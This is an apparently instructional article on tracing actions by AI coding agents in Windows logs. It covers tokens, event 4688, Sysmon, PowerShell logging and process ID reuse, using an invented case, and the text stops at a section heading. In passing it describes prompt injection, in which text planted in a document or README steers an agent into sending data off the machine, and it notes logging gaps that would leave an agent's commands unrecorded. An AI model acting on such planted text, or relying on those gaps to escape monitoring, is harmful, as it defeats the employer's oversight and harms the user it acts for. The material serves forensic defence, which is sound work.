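# Attributing actions to AI agents on managed workstations: what operating-system logs record

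## How an AI agent acts on a workstation, and why the logs name the user

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as commands or file edits, and software on the computer carries them out. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor run such agents on developers' own machines. Other agents edit documents and click through mail for office staff. An agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it, not under its own. Windows, macOS and Linux therefore record that person's name in their logs, whether the person or the agent chose the action.

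Attribution means establishing which account, process, agent session and instruction an action came from. On a managed workstation, a computer whose settings an employer controls, this usually starts with the operating system's logs. People who read those logs have mostly assumed that the account name identifies the person at the keyboard. That assumption is wrong when an agent acts under the user's account, and no error or warning appears.

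Windows can record the command lines of new processes, the text of scripts and the network connections that programs open, but administrators have to turn on most of this logging. No standard field in the log entries records that an AI acted. *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), by the consultancy Security Risk Advisors, notes the same absence in Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product. An investigator has to infer the agent's involvement from other evidence, chiefly which program started the process and any records the agent keeps.

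### From a request to a process

A language model cannot start a program. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. An ordinary program called the harness receives the call and executes it. For most agents of this kind, the harness runs on the workstation and the model runs on the provider's servers, so the action is chosen on a computer whose logs the employer does not hold.

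*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools, and the current folder and shell, and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

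The tool that runs shell commands is the most important one for the logs. In Codex, it takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and a comment in the code describes its purpose as "spawning new processes locally". OpenAI's *Local shell* describes the same arrangement for developers who build their own agents. The model sends the commands, and the developer's code runs them and returns the output.

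Bolin's example shows how much the command can differ from the user's request. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The model responds with a call for `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The user did not type that command and may not have thought of it. The operating system receives a request to start a program, much as it would from a terminal window, without the conversation that led to it.

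The following example is invented, as are all log entries below that use its names and numbers. Alice, signed in to a Windows workstation, asks a coding agent to run her project's tests and post the result. The model returns a tool call. The harness, agent.exe, starts pwsh.exe (PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell and scripting language). PowerShell sends the result to a reporting site.

| Item | Value in the constructed example |
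|---|---|
| Workstation | WS-042 |
| Account | CONTOSO\alice |
| Logon ID | 0x5f3a1 |
| Harness | agent.exe, process ID 6700 (hexadecimal 0x1a2c) |
| Process that the harness starts | pwsh.exe, process ID 12048 (hexadecimal 0x2f10) |
| Destination | reports.example.com |

The table gives the process IDs in both decimal and hexadecimal because Windows logs vary in which form they use, and a search for one form will miss the other.

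### Why the new process carries Alice's name

A process is a running program, and Windows gives each one a number. The process that starts another is its parent, so when agent.exe starts pwsh.exe, agent.exe is the parent. A process's lineage is the chain of parents that leads to it. For programs that a user opens, the chain commonly goes back to explorer.exe, which displays the Windows desktop.

Windows identifies an account by a security identifier, or SID. When Alice signs in, Windows checks her password and opens a logon session, which begins with that sign-in and has its own logon ID. It also creates an access token, an object that records the account, groups and privileges under which a process runs. The token identifies Alice and her groups by their SIDs and includes an identifier for the logon session. Microsoft's *Access tokens* lists the token's full contents, and nothing on the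 list describes who or what chose the process's actions.

Every process that runs on Alice's behalf has a copy of this token. Microsoft's *LSA logon sessions* explains that the token carries the logon ID and that Windows makes further copies of it when it creates processes. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* states that a child process inherits the user's token from its parent. So agent.exe gets a copy when Alice starts it, and pwsh.exe gets a copy when agent.exe starts that. An entry about pwsh.exe then correctly shows CONTOSO\alice and 0x5f3a1. Windows has recorded the account under which the process ran, which is the only information the token could provide.

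The copy includes Alice's rights as well as her name. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run from the terminal. An investigator therefore cannot rule out the agent by showing that only Alice had access to a file, because the agent had her access too.

*Better know a data source*, a post by Johnson for the security company Red Canary, shows how three different Windows tools recorded the same start of PowerShell. All three records name the user's account and give explorer.exe as the parent process. If an agent had started PowerShell, the records would have named the same account but a different parent. That difference is the most useful trace an agent leaves in a process record, though it depends on the agent having a recognisable program of its own.

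Red Canary's *Logon sessions* recommends using logon data to connect several processes to one user account. The logon ID does this well, but it doesn't distinguish the commands Alice typed from the ones agent.exe ran for her, because everything in her session has the same ID, 0x5f3a1. According to Microsoft's *L (Security Glossary)*, a logon ID is unique only while the computer is running, and the set of possible values resets at start-up, so a search must also specify the machine and the time.

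A process does not always inherit the logon ID of the process that started it, so an analyst who follows a single logon ID can miss some of the agent's actions. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two linked logon sessions with different IDs, one for ordinary work and one for tasks that need full privileges, as Johnson describes. If Alice were an administrator and approved such a task for the agent, the new process would carry her name but a logon ID other than 0x5f3a1. Microsoft's *CreateProcessWithLogonW function (winbase.h)* describes a function that lets a program start a process under someone else's name and password. An organisation can also give the agent a separate account from the outset, in which case the logs record that account instead.

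### Where the records come from

An event log is a set of dated entries that the operating system and other programs write as things happen. Windows keeps several. Its Security log records sign-ins and, if administrators have enabled it, new processes (event 4688). Administrators choose which kinds of event go into the Security log through settings called the audit policy. If process creation wasn't being audited when a process started, changing the policy later won't recover the missing entry.

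Many employers also run endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records activity on each machine and sends it to a central service. Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, favours EDR records over the agent's own logs because EDR is independent of the agent under investigation. But Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, which describes how the software company monitors its own developers' agents, argues that EDR tools cannot distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's, because the agent's commands run under the developer's account inside processes that the developer launched.

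Elastic is right about the account but overstates its claim about the process. In the constructed example, agent.exe is the parent of pwsh.exe, and an EDR record can show that. The claim fits better when one program, such as Cursor, contains both the agent and a terminal for the user. The process lineage may then look alike whether the user typed a command or the agent chose it. Security Risk Advisors turns such signs into a score and claims only a probable answer.

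### What attribution has to establish

An investigator tracing an action to its origin has to establish five links: the machine, the account, the process, the agent session and the instruction. An operating system can record the first three, but the session and the instruction exist only inside the agent's software and at the model's provider.

| Link | In the constructed example | Can the operating system record it? |
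|---|---|---|
| Machine | WS-042 | Yes |
| Account | CONTOSO\alice, logon ID 0x5f3a1 | Yes |
| Process | pwsh.exe (12048), which agent.exe (6700) started | Yes, with the right logging on |
| Agent session | The conversation in which the tool call arose | No |
| Instruction | Alice's request, or other text on which the model acted | No |

An agent session is one conversation between a user and an agent, and it does not correspond one-to-one with a logon session. A Claude Code user can run several conversations at once within one logon session. She can also close a conversation and resume it later under the same session ID, even if she has restarted the computer and received a new logon ID. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a text file in the user's own folders. That file links actions to the agent session, but an investigator has to match it to the system's logs by time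 and command.

The instruction behind an action is even harder to attribute, because the text that the model receives has more than one author. Alice writes the request, but her colleagues may have written the project's standing instructions, which Claude Code loads at the start of a session. The harness adds notes, and Anthropic warns that these can make the agent follow a rule the user never wrote. Files and web pages that the agent reads also enter the conversation. Some records of an agent's activity don't include all this text. Elastic's system logs each tool call but deliberately omits prompts and model responses, and the company acknowledges that its logs therefore don't show intent.

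An investigator needs more of these links for some decisions than for others. Identifying the machine is enough to disconnect an infected workstation, but an employer needs to trace the action to the instruction behind it before disciplining Alice.

### The person, the agent, or the person through the agent

Suppose someone objects to the transfer to reports.example.com. Alice may have typed the command herself, the agent may have sent the data without anyone asking, or Alice may have told the agent to send it. Security Risk Advisors describes the investigator's problem using the same three cases, and the system's logs distinguish some of them better than others.

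If Alice typed the command in an ordinary terminal, the parent of pwsh.exe would be a process other than agent.exe, and the process record could show that. Only the conversation, not the process record, can distinguish the remaining two cases, because in both, agent.exe starts pwsh.exe under Alice's account and PowerShell connects to the same address.

Even the conversation may leave it unclear whether Alice asked for the transfer. She asked the agent to post the result. If she named the site, the transfer was hers in any ordinary sense. If the model took the address from a settings file in the project, she only partly asked for the transfer, because the agent chose where to post. If an attacker planted the address in a document that the agent read, she did not ask for the transfer, and it served neither her purpose nor her employer's. This is prompt injection, in which someone inserts text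 to override an AI system's instructions. The process and the connection are the same in all three cases.

Whether Alice was asked to approve the command depends on how she had set up the agent. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks the user before it edits files or runs most shell commands, so an approval is decent evidence that she saw the command. But interactive terminal sessions now default to auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Users can also approve a type of command once and never be asked about it again. An investigator who doesn't know which mode and rules were in force at the time should not assume that the user saw the command.

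The differences matter first in incident response. If an intruder has stolen Alice's password, responders need to lock the intruder out of her account. If malicious instructions in a README file steered her agent, changing her password won't help, and responders urgently need to find the file and every other machine where an agent has read it. Elastic gives this as its first reason for recording agent activity. It also names another possible cause, a malicious MCP server (a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol).

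Staff investigations can wrongly clear an employee or wrongly blame one. Security Risk Advisors describes hypothetical cases in which an employee blames the AI for a deleted database, an unprofessional email or a visit to an inappropriate web page. The excuse is easy to make, and system logs alone will seldom refute it. An employee can even have the agent run a command so that she can blame it later. Wrongly blaming an employee is at least as serious an error. An employer who treats the account name as proof may punish someone for a command that she neither wrote nor saw.

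Auditors face this difficulty routinely, even without an incident. In their reports, they commonly assume that each account represents one accountable person. AWS's guidance on cloud accounts advises against reusing human credentials for agents, because it makes the actions of agents and people impossible to tell apart in audit logs. On workstations, this reuse is normal. Elastic counted over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines in about two months, all under its own staff's accounts.

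## Process creation and command lines on Windows

If the account name can't separate Alice from her agent, an investigator can next examine how each process started. Windows can record every process start in the Security log as event 4688, but it doesn't do so by default. Each entry lists the account, the new program and the program that started it. It can also include the command line, which is the text that specifies what the new program should do.

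Sysmon (System Monitor) is a Microsoft component that logs process, network and other activity in more detail than the Security log. It writes its own record of a process start, event 1. Sysmon has been part of Windows 11 since early 2026, but it too is off until someone enables it.

### Event 4688, field by field

In the constructed example, the model has generated a request to run test-and-post.ps1, a script in Alice's project that runs the tests and posts the result. The table shows the entry Windows would write when agent.exe starts PowerShell. The field names come from Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created*.

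| Field in Event Viewer | Name in the XML | Value in the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | TimeCreated | 2026-10-05 09:14:07 UTC |
| Computer | Computer | WS-042 |
| Creator Subject: Security ID | SubjectUserSid | S-1-5-21-…-1187 (shortened) |
| Creator Subject: Account Name and Domain | SubjectUserName, SubjectDomainName | alice, CONTOSO |
| Creator Subject: Logon ID | SubjectLogonId | 0x5f3a1 |
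| Target Subject | TargetUserSid and related fields | No separate account |
| New Process ID | NewProcessId | 0x2f10 |
| New Process Name | NewProcessName | C:\Program Files\PowerShell\7\pwsh.exe |
| Token Elevation Type | TokenElevationType | %%1936 or %%1938 |
| Mandatory Label | MandatoryLabel | S-1-16-8192 |
| Creator Process ID | ProcessId | 0x1a2c |
| Creator Process Name | ParentProcessName | C:\Program Files\Agent\agent.exe |
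| Process Command Line | CommandLine | pwsh.exe -NoProfile -File .\test-and-post.ps1 |

The Creator Subject is the account that requested the new process. Its SID is the safest value to search for, because Windows never reassigns a SID to another account. The domain name is less dependable because it may appear as CONTOSO, contoso.local or CONTOSO.LOCAL. The logon ID links the entry to event 4624, which records the sign-in.

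Windows fills in the Target Subject when the new process belongs to a different logon session from the process that requested it. In Microsoft's sample entry, the Creator Subject is the computer's own system account, while the new process runs as the user dadmin with a different logon ID. A search of the Creator Subject alone would miss dadmin's process, so an investigator looking for Alice's activity should search both fields. In the constructed example, agent.exe and pwsh.exe share one logon session, so there is no second account to record.

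Both process IDs are hexadecimal, so PowerShell appears as 0x2f10 rather than 12048. In the XML, the ProcessId field holds the ID of the creator process, here agent.exe, whereas Sysmon uses the same field name for the new process. An analyst who reuses a Sysmon query on this log will therefore get the parent process where she expects the child.

The Creator Process Name field, which Microsoft added in Windows 10, points to the agent by naming the program that started the process. Earlier versions of the entry give only the creator's process ID, so the analyst has to find the creator's own start record to learn which program it was.

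The Token Elevation Type shows how Windows handled the account's administrator rights. It depends on User Account Control, which withholds those rights from a program until the user approves them. The code %%1936 means a full token, which Microsoft associates with User Account Control being off, or with service accounts and the built-in Administrator. %%1937 means an elevated token, and %%1938 means a limited token with the administrator rights removed. Alice is not an administrator, and Microsoft's descriptions don't mention ordinary accounts like hers, so the example allows for two possible values.

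Only %%1937 would change the investigation. Microsoft advises watching for it on standard workstations because it indicates that a user ran a program with administrative privileges. When an agent is running, the code shows that the process had those privileges but not whether Alice or the agent requested them. The related Mandatory Label value shows the integrity level that Windows assigned to the process. S-1-16-8192 means medium and S-1-16-12288 means high.

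### Two settings, both off by default

Windows writes the complete entry only if an administrator has turned on two settings. *Command line process auditing*, a guide by Turner, a Microsoft support engineer, lists both as "Not configured" by default.

| | Audit Process Creation | Include command line in process creation events |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Whether Windows writes event 4688 | Whether event 4688 contains the command line |
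| Default | Not configured | Not configured |
| Policy path, under Computer Configuration > Policies | Windows Settings > Security Settings > Advanced Audit Configuration > Detailed Tracking | Administrative Templates > System > Audit Process Creation |
| Setting it directly | `auditpol.exe /set /subcategory:"Process Creation" /success:enable` | Registry value `ProcessCreationIncludeCmdLine_Enabled` = 1 |

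The registry value is a DWORD, a 32-bit number, under `HKLM\SOFTWARE\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Policies\System\Audit`. The US Defense Department's configuration guide for Windows 11 includes a check for it in item *WN11 CC 000066*. Elastic's *Audit Process Creation and Command Line* gives commands for both settings.

If only Audit Process Creation is on, Windows writes event 4688 with an empty command-line field. The constructed entry would still show that agent.exe started pwsh.exe under Alice's account at 09:14, but not which script PowerShell ran. A coding agent may start a shell hundreds of times in an afternoon, and without command lines most of those entries would look the same. In Turner's example, the log showed that wscript.exe, a Windows program that runs scripts, had started, but only the command line showed that it had run a VB script.

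Turning on the command-line setting alone achieves nothing, because it applies only when Audit Process Creation is on.

Windows' older, coarser audit settings can also overwrite the advanced ones, turning off Audit Process Creation after an administrator has enabled it. Turner recommends preventing this with a security option whose name begins "Audit: Force audit policy subcategory settings". Windows logs event 4719 when the settings are overwritten, so an investigator who finds no 4688 entries for a period should look for that event.

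Windows logs the end of a process as event 4689, "A process has exited", which LogRhythm's *V 2.0 : Process Creation/Termination Events* lists alongside 4688. A different setting, Audit Process Termination, controls event 4689. Microsoft makes no recommendation about that setting in its table of audit policies, so a workstation that follows the table may record when PowerShell started but not when it stopped.

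### What Microsoft and the Center for Internet Security recommend

The same table recommends auditing successful process creation on ordinary business computers. A stronger set of recommendations, for organisations that want more, also includes auditing failures, but this probably matters little here because Microsoft describes event 4688 only as a success event.

In *Windows 11, version 25H2 security baseline*, Munck (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that Microsoft's baseline now turns on the setting that records command lines. A baseline is a package of recommended settings that administrators download, test and apply. Munck writes that recording command lines exposes misuse of legitimate programs, such as scripting engines, with little effect on performance. In a comment on the post, Aaron Margosis wrote that Microsoft had previously made no recommendation because people too often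 put passwords in command lines. Anyone who can read the Security log can read those passwords. Microsoft's listed changes for the newer 26H2 baseline do not include this setting.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used configuration benchmarks, has reversed its advice on including command lines in process creation events. An earlier item recommended keeping the setting off because of passwords and user data, according to *Ensure 'Include command line in process creation events' is set to 'Disabled'*, a check published by the security company Tenable and based on the CIS item. A later item for Windows 11 recommends turning it on because command lines are valuable in forensic investigations, according to Tenable's *Ensure 'Include command line in process creation events' is set to 'Enabled'*. The later item belongs to Level 1, the basic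 tier of CIS recommendations. CIS also recommends that the audit policy for process creation include successes, according to Tenable's *17.3.2 Ensure 'Audit Process Creation' is set to include 'Success'*, a check from an older edition. CIS revises its benchmarks regularly, and the one for stand-alone Windows 11 machines has reached version 4.0.0, so administrators should check which edition they apply.

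Neither organisation's advice changes the Windows default. A company that set up its workstations from Microsoft's 24H2 baseline and never revised them may have years of process records with no command lines. Its investigators need to know what the settings were on the day in question, which may differ from the current policy.

### What Sysmon event 1 adds

Sysmon consists of a Windows service and a driver. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) documents the separate version that administrators have long downloaded from Sysinternals, Microsoft's collection of system tools. Sysmon writes to its own log, which Event Viewer displays under Applications and Services Logs > Microsoft > Windows > Sysmon > Operational. It records activity without analyzing it, though administrators can configure it to block a few actions, such as the creation of executable files.

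For the same start of PowerShell, the constructed Sysmon entry would include these fields:

| Field in event 1 | Value in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| UtcTime | 2026-10-05 09:14:07.312 |
| ProcessGuid | {7d3c1b52-6a5f-6ac3-9c04-000000002300} |
| ProcessId | 12048 |
| Image | C:\Program Files\PowerShell\7\pwsh.exe |
| CommandLine | pwsh.exe -NoProfile -File .\test-and-post.ps1 |
| CurrentDirectory | C:\src\billing\ |
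| User | CONTOSO\alice |
| LogonGuid | {7d3c1b52-638c-6ac3-a1f3-050000000000} |
| LogonId | 0x5f3a1 |
| Hashes | SHA1=4B7E… (shortened) |
| ParentProcessGuid | {7d3c1b52-654e-6ac3-8a03-000000002300} |
| ParentProcessId | 6700 |
| ParentImage | C:\Program Files\Agent\agent.exe |
| ParentCommandLine | agent.exe --approval auto |

CurrentDirectory is the folder the process started in. The command line names the script as `.\test-and-post.ps1`, where the dot means "in the current folder". If Alice has three projects that each contain a script of that name, event 4688 doesn't show which one PowerShell ran. Event 1 records the folder as C:\src\billing\.

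Sysmon's ParentCommandLine field shows how someone started the agent, and Sysmon repeats it in the record of every process the agent starts. The agent's own 4688 entry can contain the same text, but Alice may have started the agent before anyone turned the settings on, or so long ago that Windows has since deleted the entry. In the example, an invented option, `--approval auto`, lets the agent act without asking Alice first. This is fair evidence of how the session began, though she might have changed the mode later. The parent's command line is even more useful when an agent runs inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js, because the program's name alone would not identify the agent.

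A hash is a value computed from a file's contents, and in practice two different files do not share one. Perez (2026), in *Building a Detection Foundation*, recommends hashes for finding known malicious programs and for spotting legitimate tools under false names, because renaming a file leaves its hash unchanged. This entry contains the hash of pwsh.exe but not of the script. To get the hash of agent.exe, an analyst has to follow ParentProcessGuid to the agent's own event 1, which does not contain a hash of the script either.

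On Windows 10 and later, event 4688 already records the integrity level as the Mandatory Label. Perez also credits Sysmon with adding it, but that is no real gain on those versions.

Sysmon's configuration file determines which of these entries exist. *Process Creation*, a chapter of the community guide to Sysmon, estimates that a typical workstation starts hundreds to thousands of processes a day. It advises administrators to log everything first, then exclude what they recognise as routine. According to Microsoft's *Enable and configure Sysmon in Windows*, the line `<ProcessCreate onmatch="exclude" />`, which contains no rules, makes Sysmon log every process start. The same line with "include" in place of "exclude" would log none.

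Exclusions can remove entries needed for attribution. The guide warns against excluding a program by name alone, because malware can use the same name, and suggests conditions such as a particular program started by a particular parent. One of its examples excludes PowerShell when a software-management tool starts it. An administrator who finds that agent.exe produces thousands of entries a day might reasonably write a similar rule to exclude the commands it starts. The log would then omit the agent's commands but still include Alice's own. Sysmon records changes to its configuration as event 16, which can help an investigator work out what rules applied at the time.

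### When Windows reuses a process ID

A process ID is unique only among the processes running at one moment. After a process ends, Windows can give its number to another.

Suppose the agent's PowerShell finishes at 09:16. At 15:40 Alice opens PowerShell from the Start menu, and Windows assigns it the same process ID, 12048. A minute later she types a command that starts git.exe, a version-control program, and overwrites a colleague's work. The table continues the constructed example and shows only the second group of characters from each GUID (globally unique identifier).

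| Time (UTC) | New process | Process ID | ProcessGuid | Parent | Parent's process ID | ParentProcessGuid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | pwsh.exe | 12048 | 6a5f | agent.exe | 6700 | 654e |
| 15:40:02 | pwsh.exe | 12048 | c4d2 | explorer.exe | 5104 | 6396 |
| 15:41:10 | git.exe | 9932 | c516 | pwsh.exe | 12048 | c4d2 |

An investigator using the Security log sees that process 0x2f10, pwsh.exe, started git.exe. If she searches for the start of 0x2f10 and takes the first result, she finds the 09:14 entry, which lists agent.exe as the creator. The program name, account and logon ID all match, so she would wrongly attribute Alice's action to the agent. If the events had happened in the opposite order, she would attribute the agent's action to Alice.

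Sysmon records the parent of git.exe with the identifier c4d2, which belongs only to the PowerShell process that Alice opened, so an investigator can identify the parent without relying on process IDs.

The Security log can also identify the correct parent, with more care, as the latest process to have started with that process ID before git.exe did. If the entry from 15:40 is missing, this method wrongly identifies the agent's PowerShell as the parent, with no sign of a gap. Event 4689 would reveal the mistake by showing that the agent's PowerShell had already ended, but only if Audit Process Termination was on.

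Russinovich and Garnier describe the ProcessGuid as unique across a domain (the group of computers that an organisation manages together), so analysts can search for it in a central store of records from every workstation. The LogonGuid similarly identifies a logon session, whose ordinary ID Windows may reuse after a restart.

Windows itself has no such identifier for a process. *Process Events*, another chapter of the community guide, explains that Sysmon generates it and tracks it until the process exits. Security log entries therefore don't contain it. To connect event 4688 with event 1, an analyst has to match the machine, the time and the process ID, after converting 0x2f10 to 12048.

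### Sysmon as a built-in part of Windows

Administrators had to download Sysmon and install it on each machine until Microsoft added it to Windows 11 in early 2026. Microsoft offered it to testers on 3 February and stated in *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026) that its functions were unchanged. The first release for ordinary machines was an optional update for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2, described in Microsoft's *February 24, 2026—KB5077241 (OS Builds 26200.7922 and 26100.7922) Preview* (2026).

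The March 2026 security update then brought Sysmon to machines that don't take optional updates. Microsoft (2026) describes that update as including the previous month's optional changes, and Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5079473 released with features direct download links for offline installers* (2026) lists Sysmon among them. According to Microsoft's release notes, Sysmon was also added to version 26H1, and Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* covers Windows Server 2025 too.

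Built-in Sysmon is off by default in all of these versions. An administrator has to enable the optional feature and then run `sysmon -i`, which installs the service with its default configuration. Later Windows updates replace Sysmon's files even when it is unused, but they do not turn it on. A fully updated workstation may therefore contain Sysmon but have no Sysmon records.

Windows updates don't change a separate Sysinternals installation of Sysmon, and the built-in version stays disabled. The two cannot run together. To switch, an administrator must first uninstall the separate version, and Sysmon records nothing until the built-in one is installed. It makes sense to save the old configuration file beforehand and to note the time of the change, so that nobody later mistakes the gap in the log for a period without activity. The command `Get-Service sysmon*` shows whether a machine already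 has Sysmon.

Unlike the separate version, the built-in version also translates the readable text of its events into the computer's language. The XML stays the same in every language. A company whose scripts parse the text may need to rewrite them before it switches its German or Japanese workstations to the built-in version.

### What a command line proves

Event 4688 and event 1 both record the launch of a program. In the constructed example, they show that agent.exe started pwsh.exe under Alice's account at 09:14 with a command to run test-and-post.ps1. This is good evidence that the script was meant to run, but weaker evidence of anything that happened afterwards.

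The command line gives the script's name but not its contents. Coding agents edit files as well as run them, so the agent may have rewritten test-and-post.ps1 a minute before launching it. Two identical command lines an hour apart can therefore record different actions, and an investigator who opens the script a week later cannot assume that PowerShell ran the same text. How much a command line reveals also depends partly on how the harness was built. If agent.exe had instead passed the model's whole command to PowerShell as an argument, the entry would contain that command.

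The "(S)" in Microsoft's title for event 4688 marks a success audit, which means only that Windows created the process. The entry would be identical if every test had failed or if the reporting site had refused the result. Sysmon event 5, which records a process ending, contains the time, the process ID and the ProcessGuid. An analyst can use it to calculate that PowerShell ran for two minutes. That would be long enough to run the tests, but it doesn't show that they passed or that the script posted anything.

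Later process records can show some of what the script did. If it started a separate test program, that program would have its own entry, with pwsh.exe as its parent, showing that the script got at least that far. Posting the result may create no process record, because PowerShell can send a web request without starting another program. For that step, the investigator needs a record of the network connection or the DNS lookup, which Sysmon can log as events 3 and 22, respectively.

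Process records also omit commands that a harness sends to a shell it has already opened. If agent.exe started PowerShell once and passed it forty commands, Windows would record the launch of pwsh.exe and of any programs those commands started. An investigator would need PowerShell's own logs to recover the commands themselves.

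## PowerShell and other script activity on Windows

The process records for WS-042 show that agent.exe started PowerShell with test-and-post.ps1, but not what the script contained. PowerShell can record that itself in three ways. Script block logging records the text of the code that PowerShell processes, as event 4104. Module logging records the commands that ran and the values passed to them, as event 4103. Transcription saves a session's input and output to a text file. All three are off by default, although PowerShell still logs some code that looks suspicious.

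Windows PowerShell 5.1, which comes with Windows, and PowerShell 7, which users or administrators install separately, have different settings and logs. An employer that has configured only version 5.1 can miss everything an agent does in version 7.

### What each record contains

| | Script block logging | Module logging | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Commands, functions and scripts, typed or automated | Commands from the modules an administrator has selected | Whole PowerShell sessions |
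| What PowerShell writes | The text of the code | Command names, parameter values and some output | Commands and the output they display |
| Where | Event 4104 in PowerShell's Operational log | Event 4103 in the same log | A text file, by default in the user's Documents folder |
| Default | Off, apart from warnings about suspicious code | Off | Off |

A script block is a piece of code that PowerShell compiles as a unit, such as a script, a function or a single typed command. PowerShell writes event 4104 when it compiles a block, as Perez explains. In the constructed example, the entry would preserve the text of test-and-post.ps1 as it stood at 09:14, even if the agent rewrote the file a minute later. It would not show which lines ran. If the script posts the result only when the tests pass, the entry would contain the posting command even if they failed. Administrators can also have PowerShell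 log when each block starts and stops, but Microsoft's *about_Group_Policy_Settings* warns that this generates a high volume of events.

Event 4104 is particularly useful when a program passes PowerShell a command encoded in Base64, which is unreadable at a glance. The command line in event 4688 shows the encoded string, while event 4104 shows the decoded command. If a script's code has itself been obscured, event 4104 shows the obscured code. When such a script unpacks and runs more code, PowerShell logs the new code in a separate event, and that code may be readable.

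PowerShell also has a built-in list of suspicious terms. If a script block contains one of them, PowerShell writes event 4104 as a warning even if nobody has turned on script block logging, according to Perez. Ordinary 4104 entries have the level Verbose. A log that contains only warnings therefore suggests that full logging was off, and test-and-post.ps1 could have run without appearing in it.

These warnings may explain a disagreement about the default. Tenable's *18.10.87.1 Ensure 'Turn on PowerShell Script Block Logging' is set to 'Enabled'* lists the default as "Enabled", while according to Microsoft's instructions an administrator has to turn on full logging. Leaving the policy unconfigured is also different from disabling it, which Microsoft describes as stopping PowerShell from logging script input.

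To use module logging, an administrator has to turn it on and choose which modules (packages of PowerShell commands) to log. Each module has a property called LogPipelineExecutionDetails, which is false by default. Perez recommends entering an asterisk to select every module.

Events 4103 and 4104 can answer different questions about the same command. Suppose the constructed script posts the result with this line:

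`Invoke-RestMethod -Uri $settings.Url -Method Post -Body $result`

The script reads the address from a settings file in the project, so event 4104 contains only the name `$settings.Url`. Event 4103 would contain the values that PowerShell passed to the command, including the intended destination, `https://reports.example.com/`, and the text of the result. PowerShell would log these values only if the selected modules included Microsoft.PowerShell.Utility, which contains Invoke-RestMethod.

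NXLog's *Logging PowerShell activity* explains how to collect event 4103 from Windows PowerShell's Operational log and extract its ContextInfo field, which describes the session in which the command ran. An accepted answer on a Microsoft-run forum (2024) lists a different event for module logging, number 800, in an older log named "Windows PowerShell". Both logs are worth searching.

Transcription can record what the commands displayed. In the constructed run, this might include a list of failed tests or an error message from the reporting site. The transcription policy also covers other applications that use the PowerShell engine. Each transcript's filename includes "PowerShell_transcript", the computer's name and the session's start time. Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Windows 10 EMS Gateway v2.0.0.audit* lists transcription as disabled by default, though a user can still start a transcript with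 the Start-Transcript command.

Transcripts are weaker evidence when they are stored in the default location, the user's Documents folder, because Alice or an agent that runs under her account can edit or delete them there. Perez recommends writing them to a network share where users can add files but not read them back. All three records can contain passwords. For the two event types, administrators can reduce this exposure with Protected Event Logging, which encrypts the logged text.

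### Separate settings for PowerShell 5.1 and PowerShell 7

| | Windows PowerShell 5.1 | PowerShell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | powershell.exe | pwsh.exe |
| Log for events 4103 and 4104 | Microsoft-Windows-PowerShell/Operational | PowerShellCore/Operational |
| Policies, under Administrative Templates | Windows Components > Windows PowerShell | PowerShell Core |
| Registry key for script block logging | `HKLM\Software\Policies\Microsoft\Windows\PowerShell\ScriptBlockLogging` | `HKLM\Software\Policies\Microsoft\PowerShellCore\ScriptBlockLogging` |
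| Configuration file | None | powershell.config.json |
| Extra step | None | Register the event provider |

Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* explains that PowerShell 7 cannot write to a Windows event log until someone registers its event provider, the component through which a program writes events. If the installer hasn't done this, an administrator runs `$PSHOME\RegisterManifest.ps1` with full privileges, where `$PSHOME` is the folder that contains PowerShell. Microsoft also says to run the script after an update. Without registration, turning on the policy produces no entries, and the automatic warnings about suspicious code don't reach the log either.

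The Group Policy editor may not show the PowerShell 7 policies at first. PowerShell 7 includes their templates and a script, InstallPSCorePolicyDefinitions.ps1, that installs them. Each policy has a "Use Windows PowerShell Policy setting" option, which copies the corresponding value from version 5.1. Administrators have to select this option, but then they don't need to maintain two sets of values.

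Perez recommends the configuration file for version 7. It works, but Microsoft's *about_PowerShell_Config* states that a file in `$PSHOME` applies only to sessions from that installation, and that any policy in the registry takes precedence. A workstation can have several copies of PowerShell 7, and Claude Code now detects those from the Microsoft Store, a standard installer and .NET's tool system, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). If an administrator has configured one copy and the agent uses another, PowerShell won't apply the file, a problem that Group Policy avoids.

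Profiles are also a poor place for commands that turn on logging. A profile is a script that PowerShell normally runs at the start of a session, and Microsoft describes how to turn on module logging for a whole computer by adding commands to the all-users profile. But according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's PowerShell tool doesn't load profiles, and the constructed command line includes `-NoProfile`, which also prevents them from loading. Logging that depends on a profile would record Alice's interactive sessions but miss the agent's.

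Suppose the administrators of WS-042 prepared it by following *Configure Windows event logging to ensure the proper events are logged*, a guide from Splunk, which sells log-search software. The guide lists events 4688, 4103 and 4104 as ones to log. For 4103 and 4104, the PowerShell events, it gives only the policy path for version 5.1. Its automated set-up script covers even less, turning on script block logging but not module logging or transcription.

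On this machine, agent.exe starts pwsh.exe, which is version 7. Windows writes event 4688 as before, but PowerShell writes no ordinary 4104 event, no 4103 event and no transcript. Event 4688 identifies the process as pwsh.exe, whose events belong in the PowerShell 7 log, not the 5.1 log. An investigator who checks only the 5.1 log could reasonably conclude that logging was working and the agent had run no script, because that log may contain many entries from the same morning made by management software and security scanners.

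### Rejoining a split script and finding its process

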